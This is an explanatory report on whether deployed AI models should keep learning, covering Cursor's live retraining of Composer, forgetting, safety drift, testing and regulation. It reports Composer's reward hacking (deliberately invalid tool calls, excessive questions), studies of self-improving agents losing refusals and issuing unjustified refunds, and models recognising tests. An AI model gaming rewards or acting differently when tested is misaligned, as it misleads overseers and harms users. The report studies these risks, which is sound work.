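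In that model, the researchers have to set the agent's capacity by hand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making the agent a small program that runs inside its environment. The environment could be Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which simple rules turn cells black or white. Because the environment contains the agent, it is always larger than the agent.

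They give the agent an unusual aim, which they call interactivity:

$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past}).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that can produce a given sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but easy to predict from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent seeking high interactivity would always benefit from more capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

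The second result depends heavily on the choice of interactivity as the aim. Because $K$ generally can't be computed, Lewandowski and colleagues' learning algorithm estimates interactivity by measuring how much lower the error is for a predictor that keeps updating than for one that has stopped. An agent whose predictor never updates therefore scores zero by definition. A firm that wants accurate tax returns has no reason to pursue interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that it measures a general ability to adapt, but they call this "speculative and philosophical".

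### Does a notebook count as learning?

In the 2024 version, the state includes whatever the agent carries forward, so a frozen model that keeps adding useful notes has not stopped learning. In the 2025 version's general proof, an agent stops learning when its internal state no longer changes, so the same model is still learning if its notes count as part of the agent. The learning algorithm is stricter, because the parameters of both its predictor and its policy must keep changing. A model with fixed weights would not meet that requirement unless its notes counted as parameters.

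Notes can easily raise the limit on capacity, but they do not remove it. The courier could carry a notebook that lists all 1,000 streets and look up the right page each morning. Under the 2024 definition, the notebook adds to $c$. But that definition assumes that the agent makes the best possible prediction from what its state contains. A real model may not find the right page, or may read it and still fail, as Sonnet 5 often did after corrections.

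The formal versions therefore do not settle the saxophone argument, because it concerns skills that a model cannot acquire by reading. The courier can learn from a notebook which streets are icy, but not how to cycle on ice. If a frozen model lacks such a skill, its users have to wait for a release that has it.

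## What happens when a deployed model's weights keep changing?

The wait for a new release can be as short as five hours. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, used its customers' reactions to retrain Composer, a model that writes code, and could release new versions several times a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how this worked. (By November 2026 the company's home page, Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under its models instead of Composer, so the process may have changed since.)

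### A new version every five hours

Developers usually train coding models in simulated projects. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately, but simulating the programmer is much harder, so Cursor also trained Composer on real sessions.

In each cycle, Cursor recorded how people responded to the current version of Composer and condensed billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which are scores for what the model did. It then adjusted all of Composer's weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely. The company ran tests on the new version, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check that nothing important had become much worse. If the new version passed, it replaced the old one and the cycle started again.

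The short cycle also made the training more reliable, because nearly all the feedback applied to the version Cursor was about to update. Older feedback would have scored actions that the current version might no longer take, and would have made Cursor more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helped. Even fresh feedback was noisy, so each update needed a lot of it.

Cursor tested updates to Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gave no margins of error. The test also doesn't show how much the speed of the update cycle contributed. A monthly release trained on the same kind of feedback might have achieved much of the improvement.

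Each version of Composer had fixed weights while it served users, so Composer was a series of frozen models with a very short release cycle. Such a cycle can keep up with weekly changes in customers' needs, but a release every two months cannot. If a developer needs two five-hour cycles to catch up with each week's change, the latest model is out of date for 10 of the week's 168 hours, or 6% of the time. Noisy feedback would probably make Cursor take longer to catch up.

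A fast cycle also helps only with changes that many customers share, because updating weights takes far more examples than one person's work provides. Dwarkesh Patel points out that Cursor's earlier model Tab, which suggests edits, learned from over 400 million requests a day, all of which trained it to predict which edits users would accept. He had seen no product that learned different things for different users in this way. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but a small firm with unusual conventions would still have to rely on notes.

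### Gaming the feedback

Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work. The model reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which must be in the right format. In one case, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

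The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user a question instead. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward always encouraged more questions. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Reward hacking also happens in ordinary training. But when a deployed model keeps learning, its training depends on a whole commercial product, so a flaw anywhere in how that product collects or scores feedback can teach the model a bad habit. The next release can then bring that habit to every customer within hours.

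### Updates that make a model worse

Fresh data can mislead a model even when it isn't gaming anything. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) compared ways of updating a fraud detector that was already in use. Its training examples all had the same selection bias, meaning that they did not represent the cases the detector would face. (This happens, for example, if a firm blocks suspicious payments and so never finds out which of them were honest.)

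At the same false-alarm level, a carefully tuned update caught 7.69 percentage points less of the fraud than the frozen detector. Retraining from scratch was even worse. The retrained detector could not match the frozen one's precision at any setting, and its precision was about 42 points lower when the two caught the same share of fraud. The best option was to leave the detector frozen and add rules written by a language model, which caught 2.26 points more. Updating more often would not have helped, because the problem was in the data.

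Developers can also miss the damage if they measure it the wrong way. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated driving planners, the programs that choose a car's path, with new driving logs. A standard measure of forgetting compares a model's final score on a task with its score just after it trained on that task. Suppose the deployed planner scores 90 on some kind of traffic, an update trained on that traffic lowers the score to 80, and it stays there. The measure shows no forgetting, although the car now drives worse. In 12 pooled runs, one planner lost driving performance while the standard measure detected no change. *ContinualDrive* therefore compares every update with the planner already on the road.

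Manufacturers often face the opposite problem of too little old data, because storage limits and data rules can prevent them from keeping the records they would need to retrain a model fully. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, get around this by reconstructing old examples from the model itself. Training tends to place the boundary between two categories as far as possible from the nearest examples, so the final weights contain information about those examples. The method uses the weights to approximate the examples, then mixes these approximations with new data.

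Janetzky and colleagues tested this at the engineering company Bosch, on predictive maintenance with data from a high-volume machining process and on streaming data from its machines. They report large gains when they add the method to existing ways of updating models. This is good evidence that forgetting matters in real factories and that developers can reduce it, but the comparison is between updating methods, so it does not show that any of them beats a model left unchanged.

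Some small models do learn continuously. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating and cooling system whose forecasting model updates its weights in every control cycle. The model has only about 14,000 weights for each group of units, and each forecast can be checked against the next reading. Even so, the system uses five sets of checks to control how readings change the weights, such as rejecting missing or implausible values and limiting the size of each update. Composer's task was much harder to automate this way, because a user's annoyance measures error far less directly than a temperature reading does.

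### Networks that update part of themselves

Researchers have also designed language models whose weights change as they read. In Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, most of the network stays fixed but a small network inside it acts as a memory. For each token, the model produces a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, roughly a label and the content to store under it. The memory $M$ tries to produce the value from the key, and its error is

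$$\ell_t=\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2.$$

The memory's weights then change as follows:

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell_t,\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t.$$

A surprising token usually produces a large gradient $\nabla\ell_t$, so surprising text changes the memory most. The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries some of the surprise over to the next tokens, and $\alpha_t$ sets how quickly old content fades. If $\alpha_t$ stays at 0.01 and nothing refreshes a stored item, 37% of it remains after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. The model learns during training how to set $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ for each token.

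Unlike the KV cache, this memory stays the same size however much the model reads. After training for the task, Titans answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a test that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens. But the largest version in the original experiments had only 760 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

*Nested Learning* (2025), by the same team, introduced Hope, a model with several memories that update at different speeds. A fast memory might update every few hundred tokens and a slow one every few thousand, so the model can store new information quickly without immediately overwriting older information. In one experiment, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text in their context. An ordinary model lost much of its ability to translate Manchu when it moved on to Kalamang. A version of Hope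 with three levels of memory did almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

Titans and Hope are not frozen, but they are adaptive only if a product saves their updated memory between sessions. Saving a separate memory for each user would make the models more expensive to run. A server can efficiently process many people's requests together because they all use the same weights, and it loses some of that efficiency if each person's memory is different.

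### Turning a session into weights

Another approach keeps the network's design unchanged and trains the model on what it learned in a session. For example, the bank's support agent wrote a rule that customers who lose a card abroad should get a virtual card first. The model with this rule in its context is the teacher, and the same model without the rule is the student. As the student works through a case, the training program compares its probabilities with the teacher's at each token and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer.

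If $x$ is the case, $c$ the rule and $y$ the student's response, the aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D\bigl(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t}),\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token and $D$ measures how much they differ. At the point where the agent decides what to do, the teacher might give the virtual card a probability of 90% and the student 30%. When the agent greets the customer, the two already agree, so the training changes little there.

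This is on-policy self-distillation. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) contrasts it with the off-policy form, in which the teacher writes the responses and the student trains on them. On-policy training corrects the student in situations it gets into.

On-policy training also seems to cause less forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used expert demonstrations as the context. Their models did better on new tasks than models trained to copy the demonstrations directly, and forgot substantially less. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two forms on programming problems. Copying the teacher's answers taught the model less about programming than on-policy training did,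 and did more harm to its other abilities. The same kind of teacher was available in both cases, so it matters whether the teacher or the student writes the responses.

Patel thinks the method is a promising way to use what models learn at work, because it doesn't need a task with a checkable answer. A user could approve a week's work, and the model could then absorb what it had learned that week. But the student copies whatever the teacher does, including any mistaken lessons from the session. The teacher also gives poor guidance after the student makes an error, because it has to comment on a course of action it would never have taken. Patel suggests that the teacher could rewrite the response from the error onwards.

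Models may not fully absorb the context either. If a model had fully absorbed a rule, restoring the rule to its context should make no difference. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested this in 14 set-ups, covering system instructions, text games and mathematics, and found that restoring the context did make a difference in most of them. Sometimes the context still helped, so the model had absorbed it only partly. In other cases, restoring it turned correct answers into wrong ones. A bank that trained its agent on a rule and left the rule in the agent's notes could therefore get worse results than before.

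### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

According to the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers knew early on that a network might forget old tasks as it learned new ones, but some expected the effect to be mild. It turned out to be severe, and work in 2013 confirmed that modern deep networks had the same problem. Language models have it too. The small model that Bi and colleagues trained on household chores lost more than half of its science score.

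Much of the forgetting happens early in an update. *FOREVER* (2026) measured how fast a small language model's error on old tasks grew while it trained on new ones. It grew by 0.0023 per step in the first 60 steps, 0.0018 in the next 60 and 0.0010 in the 60 after that, so the first 60 steps caused about 45% of the total increase. A shorter update therefore causes less forgetting, but halving its length cuts forgetting by less than half.

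*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy. A developer can mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks, or add new weights for new tasks. Each involves a compromise. Protecting old skills too strictly leaves the model little room to learn, and adding weights for every task makes it ever larger.

Keeping old examples can largely prevent an agent from losing old skills. *ESCROW* (2026) followed a business agent through four rounds of updates, each based on 15 days of feedback from live use. Without a record of earlier cases, its success on problems it had already solved fell from 85.7% to 70%. When every update also had to work on the old cases, success stayed near 84%, and the agent learned from new cases about as well as before. These updates appear to have changed the agent's stored rules, not its weights,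 so a system with frozen weights can also lose old skills if nobody checks its rules against past cases.

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues published experiments in which a network learned to tell one pair of image types apart, then another pair, and so on. It got 89% of images right on early tasks but 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network with no hidden layers. Over time, many of its units stopped responding to any input, and others came to duplicate one another. Resetting a few of the least useful units at regular intervals largely prevented the decline.

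If a developer replaces a model after a few months, a loss that takes 2,000 tasks to develop may never affect it. Retraining from scratch avoids both problems if the developer still has the old data. According to *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026), insurers have reason to prefer retraining their pricing models from scratch, partly because frequent changes are hard to make in a regulated industry. But a large language model costs far more to retrain than a pricing model, so its developer has more to gain from updating the existing weights.

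### Do safeguards weaken?

A model also learns its tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it can lose that tendency too. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after they improved themselves. Nobody deliberately gave these agents harmful training data. In one group, each model invented programming and reasoning problems, solved them, and trained on the results. In another, an agent that operates a computer trained on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. The researchers also tested two systems with fixed weights. One wrote strategies for itself after attempting software tasks, and the other searched for the best sequence of steps for writing code.

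| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7-billion-weight coding model) | Refuses to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights (14-billion-weight coding model) | Refuses to write malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Weights (computer-use agent) | Completes unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Notes only | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Sequence of steps only | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

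On a broader test of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell gradually over 200 training steps, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points, in the four models that trained on their own problems. The computer-use agent avoided phishing sites at first but clicked on them afterwards. It became safer in one of the ten categories, which involved CAPTCHAs.

These results show that safeguards can weaken without an attacker, but not that learning from a system's own experience is especially dangerous. Shao and colleagues did not compare it with an equal amount of ordinary training, which can also weaken safeguards. Three of the five systems in the table started out refusing about a third of malicious requests or fewer. The agents learned from practice tasks, whereas a product like Composer learns from customers.

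The largest fall in the table, 45 percentage points, happened in a system that searched for better steps but never changed its weights, so freezing the weights is evidently not enough to keep behaviour safe. The system had settled on making three attempts and combining them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious code was often the most harmful.

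Notes can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and it behaved much less safely. Composer asked too many questions for a similar reason, since both systems had found an easy way to get a good score.

Repairs were only partly successful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64%. Telling the note-keeping agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Deleting the notes would restore the original agent. If the weights have changed, the developer needs a saved copy of the earlier version, and going back to it discards everything useful the model has learned since.

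### Tests that expire

Safety test results describe the version of the model that was tested. If a test takes a week and the model changes every five hours, users will have a version about 33 updates newer by the time the results arrive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations of a learning system therefore have something like a half-life. The system may gain abilities that the testers did not find, or stop refusing requests that it refused during testing. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Continuous testing could make this worse if the system learns from the tests.

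Small changes are a particular problem because they add up. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each update lowers this by 0.1 percentage points. A developer would need to test each version on about 80,000 requests to reliably distinguish such a drop from chance. After 100 updates, or three weeks at Cursor's fastest pace, the model would refuse only 89%. Testing about 40 requests would reveal that fall if the developer compared the model with the version from three weeks earlier, but comparing each version only with the one before could miss every drop.

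The Oxford initiative proposes limits on drift, which would require a new evaluation once a model had moved too far from the version that testers approved. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) tested a strict version of this on a model that learned from a stream of computer code. The program kept an update only if, at each of 2,560 fixed points in reference texts, the most likely next token stayed the same and the full set of probabilities changed only slightly. Otherwise it restored the earlier weights. A model could pass such a check and still have changed in situations that the reference texts don't cover.

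Detailed logs of what a model learned could help investigators trace a failure to its cause. But keeping a series of versions could also let an attacker infer when a particular record entered the training data. *Timing is Everything* (2026) describes an attack that does this by putting the same question to successive versions of a model and comparing the answers. If versions are only hours apart, such an attack could presumably date a record to within hours.

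A third proposal is to keep a system's safeguards in stable parts, separate from the parts that learn. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) does something similar for robots by placing a fast-learning component over a frozen one. This separation makes it easy to undo a bad lesson, but it doesn't guarantee that the safeguards keep working. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with notes, the agent refused far less often even though the part that held its safeguards was frozen. Developers would therefore need to test the combined system, even if the stable parts are well protected.

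The Oxford initiative also hopes that researchers could monitor the parts of a network that produce refusals to check that they still work after each update. That could reveal damage before it affects behaviour and would be quicker than sending the model thousands of requests. But current methods for finding these parts assume a fixed network, and no one has a mature way to track the parts through thousands of updates.

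### Faults that only users reveal

Fixed tests also have gaps, and Jackson and colleagues argue that live use can expose what they miss. If a model finds a way to cheat in a simulation, its score goes up and nothing outside the simulation reveals the cheating. Real programmers need working code, so they complain or undo the edit, and their reactions help developers find the flaw in the reward that the model exploited.

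Composer's history supports this only in part. Cursor found and fixed both faults, but it caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The reward that had encouraged those questions came from users' reactions. Live use is best at exposing faults that annoy the user, and much worse at exposing faults that please the user, such as an undeserved refund, or that harm someone else, such as help with writing malicious code. For those, a developer still needs tests with answers that don't depend on whether the user is happy.

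The developer of a frozen model can also read users' complaints and fix the faults in the next release. With a five-hour cycle, fixes reach users much sooner, but the developer has much less time to test them.

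## Do competition and law let developers keep a deployed model fixed?

While a developer tests a new model, the old one stays in service, its knowledge goes out of date and its rivals improve. The old model can look up recent news, but it will still lack the abilities its rivals have gained.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

In 2021 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues measured how well language models predict text written after their training ends. They tested two models on documents from 2018 and 2019, one trained only on older text and the other also trained on text from those years. The outdated model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about each next word, was 6% and 16% higher on two collections of news and 8% higher on scientific abstracts. It did worse on documents further from its training period, and making the model larger did not solve the problem.

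Smaller predictive models also lose accuracy over time. In 2022 Daniel Vela and colleagues tested four standard kinds on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and found a decline in 91% of cases. Some models stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, so a model's accuracy in its first few months is a poor guide to how long it will stay accurate.

How much outdated facts affect a customer depends on which facts change. Suppose 2% of the facts that a support desk relies on change every month. A model that answers from its weights would be right about 94% of them after three months and 78% after a year. If the model instead looks the facts up in a current file, its age hardly matters. Outdated facts alone therefore give a developer little reason to change the weights.

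### Rivals that improve

No file can make up for a rival's greater ability. The evaluation group METR measures ability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model starts level with its best rivals and the trend holds, then after $t$ months their horizon is longer than its own by a factor of

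$$2^{t/3.6}.$$

After a year, that factor is about 10.

How much this matters depends on the work. Suppose one model has a horizon of two hours and another 20 hours, and that success falls from 80% to 50% when a task gets five times longer. On tasks that take a person one minute, the weaker model succeeds 98% of the time and the stronger one more than 99%. On ten-hour tasks, the weaker model succeeds 20% of the time and the stronger one 64%. A year-old model could therefore remain a sensible choice for sorting emails but a poor one for building software.

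The factor of 10 is approximate. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean a factor of 17 after a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons changed considerably, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. An error of 10% in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the factor between 8 and 13.

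A more serious doubt is that the trend may not hold outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect how quickly a fixed model falls behind, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If that is right, fixed models fall behind more slowly in real work than on METR's tasks.

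Even if the trend holds everywhere, it doesn't show that a model's weights must change while it is in use. The trend is based on public models that are mostly fixed versions, so the tenfold gain comes largely from replacing one frozen model with another. A developer that matches the best rivals with a new release every two months would never fall behind by more than a factor of 1.5. With a release every six months, the gap would reach a factor of 3.2.

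METR's tasks also leave out much of what learning on the job would add. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, and compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer with little context. If a system had spent six months learning how one office works, that knowledge would not raise its score.

### How long models last

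Developers usually withdraw a model one to two and a half years after its release. The table gives examples from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's published schedule, with time counted from the date in each version's name.

| Model version | Withdrawal date | Time in service | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2026 | 12 months | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2026 | 14 months | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
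| GPT-5 | December 2026 | 16 months | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Claude Haiku 3 | April 2026 | 25 months | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | January 2027 | 29 months | GPT-6 Luna |

The developers chose these dates, and some customers would have kept using the old models longer. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* (2026) gives improved reliability and a simpler choice of models as the reasons. Keeping an old model available takes chips and staff that could serve its successor.

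Customers who lock in a version can therefore postpone change but not avoid it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models. Both advise customers to test the replacement on their own work first. Some of OpenAI's customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep a model after its shutdown date, so how long a model stays available depends partly on money. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host.

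Some users object to losing a model even when its replacement is more capable. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company brought it back for paying users within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so that share could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

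They were loyal to a particular way of replying, which a more capable successor might not share. Anthropic has published guidance for people who have to switch models. It also says it will preserve the weights of retired models, though only the company can decide to bring one back.

Developers can't withdraw open-weight models in the same way, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can go on running them. A firm that is willing to run the hardware can keep the same model for ten years. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, open-weight models accounted for about a third of the text processed by late 2025. Many of those models were new, so the figure reflects demand for models that customers can control rather than for old ones.

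### Would learning in deployment reward the leader?

The commercial case for fixed models could weaken if rival models began to improve from use. Dwarkesh Patel predicted in August 2026 that the best model would then attract the most users, learn the most from them and get further ahead. In terms of the earlier commuter example, the advantage of learning would grow with the learner's share of users, and nothing would push a frozen rival's share back up.

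The size of this effect depends on how quickly the value of extra experience declines. Suppose a model fails on 20% of steps after a million sessions, and every tenfold increase in sessions halves its failure rate. A leader with 10 million sessions then fails on 10% of steps, while a follower with one million fails on 20%. Once the leader has a billion sessions and the follower has 100 million, the rates are 2.5% and 5%. The leader still has ten times as much experience, but the gap in failure rates has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

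Many customers would hardly notice the remaining difference on a single step. But if a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, the leader completes 60% of tasks and the follower 36%. Diminishing returns therefore protect a follower much better in short tasks that tolerate mistakes than in long projects, where the trend in time horizons already puts old models at the greatest disadvantage.

The leader's advantage has other limits. Experience of changing conditions goes out of date, so last year's billion sessions may be less useful than last month's. Rivals can also study a leading model's answers and train on similar ones, as far as the law and the leader's terms of service allow. Cursor reported only modest gains from live feedback for Composer, the one large product known to have worked this way.

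#### Pressure to release sooner

Patel also expects developers to release their best models earlier. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from use, a model held back like this would miss four months of experience with public users, and a competitor with a weaker model could catch up by releasing first.

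A developer that delays releasing a model already gives up much of its lead, because at METR's rate the best time horizons more than double in four months. If the model learned from use, delay could also slow its later improvement. The pressure to release early would be weaker than Patel suggests if internal use supplied much of the same experience. A developer's own engineers bring the model hard problems and can explain what went wrong, but they are less useful for teaching it how a hospital or a law firm works.

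#### Switching costs

A programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Patel argues that programmers would lose this freedom if the assistant improved with every session, because switching suppliers would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience at the organisation. The supplier could then charge more.

Suppose a model that has learned a firm's routines saves $10,000 a month more than a fresh one, and a replacement would need six months of steady improvement to catch up. Switching would cost the firm about $30,000 in lost savings, so its supplier could charge up to that much extra before the firm had reason to leave. But a rival could offer the firm a $30,000 discount to switch, expecting to recover it once the firm was locked in. Suppliers would then compete when customers sign up, and new customers would get better terms than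 old ones.

The lock-in depends on where the model keeps what it has learned. Updated weights are tied to one developer's model, while notes are text that another model can read. Mistral Large did better at the banking tasks with Sonnet 5's notes than with its own. A firm worried about its supplier's prices therefore has a reason to choose a frozen model with good notes, even if a learning model would do the work slightly better. Patel expects many firms to face a harder choice, because the supplier's learning feature may be too valuable to give up.

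Customers can also lose models they trained themselves. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some models, which means training a version on their own examples, but it shuts these versions down along with the base model. It is also closing self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. A firm that put its know-how into a fine-tuned model has to find another way to keep it.

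#### Whose data, and whose weights?

A developer needs its customers' permission to train on how they use its model. OpenAI and Anthropic have long said that they don't train on business customers' data by default. Patel predicts that developers will offer discounts for access to difficult, valuable work, and may withhold their best models from firms that decline.

Such offers are likely to work better on some firms than on others. A hospital has legal duties to its patients that a discount does not remove. A trading firm has reason to refuse because any method a shared model learns from its sessions could help its competitors. The firms with the most valuable knowledge often have the most to lose by sharing it, so the leader might get plenty of routine sessions but few of the ones it most wants.

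Separate weights for each customer would solve part of this problem but, like separate memories, would cost more to run. Patel estimates that a server running a model like DeepSeek V3 has to process more than 2,400 streams of text at once with the same weights to make full use of its hardware. A firm with 1,200 employees, each keeping two agents busy, would roughly reach that number. Serving one person with their own full set of weights might be more than 100 times less efficient.

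A cheaper option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a server adds to a shared, frozen base. According to Transformer, each needs only as much memory as a short phone video, but adapters cannot handle large changes in skill. If big improvements required full sets of weights, the market would probably divide. Large organisations could have models that learn from their work, while individuals and small firms would go on sharing fixed ones and adding notes. Patel also expects models with different experience to become more varied, so they could share fewer mistakes.

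### Locked and adaptive medical software

Regulators can make it easier to keep a model fixed by requiring new approval for changes. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper that distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result every time it receives the same input, while an adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, so the same scan could get a different result next month. The AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked.

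"Locked" is stricter than "frozen", because a diagnostic model with fixed weights is frozen but not locked if its notes on past patients change its answers.

Makers of medical devices normally need a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let them get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, a plan should describe the changes, set out the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The plan can also cover updates that the software applies automatically.

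For example, a company that sells software for finding lung nodules could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan might require every update to find at least 92% of nodules in a fixed test set and to raise no more false alarms than before. An update that met those conditions could go to hospitals at once. Retraining the software to diagnose pneumonia would fall outside the plan and need a separate application.

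The rules therefore favour predictable change more than keeping a device completely fixed. They suit a narrow device with a measurable error rate much better than a general assistant, whose maker could hardly list in advance everything it might learn. They also make it easier to leave a working device alone, because improving it requires writing a plan or applying again, and rivals face the same burden.

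### Planned change under EU law

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea. It imposes its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements, and *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under *Recital 128*, changes from learning after sale don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

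The law can favor a system that learns over one whose developer replaces its model. If a provider planned and assessed how its hiring tool would adapt, the tool can change every week without a new assessment. Another provider that swaps the language model inside its tool for a much better one may need a new assessment because nobody planned for that model. The legal difference depends on the planning, regardless of whether the weights change.

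CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank with input from members including Apple and Microsoft, covers cases where it is unclear how the Act applies. In one, a retailer retrains a hiring tool on the most recent 12 months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, which leaves the code and training data unchanged but may change the risk to applicants. Providers also have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the original assessment, according to the paper. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but leaves more room for later changes.

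Another of CERRE's cases shows how a fixed system can get worse because a system it relies on improves. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. Its estimates feed a system that advises on anaesthetic doses and another that warns of deterioration on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows an agreed plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now has a different meaning, and the ward system's alarm thresholds are still based on the old one, so it may miss patients it would have caught before.

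These rules do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the requirements for uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment changed little of substance and mainly delayed the requirements.

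For now, the law affects developers mostly through their expectations. A company designing a hiring tool in late 2026 knows that unplanned changes may be expensive from 2028, but not exactly what a sufficient plan will have to include. That uncertainty gives it some reason to choose the system that is simplest to document, which is usually one that doesn't keep learning.

### Laws written for a finished product

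This approach suits general-purpose models badly, because they have no single intended purpose to compare a change with. The EU's Act and California's SB 53 instead identify the largest models partly by training computation. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that this measure would become less reliable if models gained abilities after release. Each user could also end up with a different model, and auditors who examined the version the developer released would learn little about the version in a particular laboratory.

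The problem is smaller when the developer updates the model. SB 53 counts the computation a developer uses for later training as well as for the original run. If a developer trained a model with 90% of the threshold and later updates added another 10%, the model would reach the threshold. Changes that customers make on their own computers are much harder to count.

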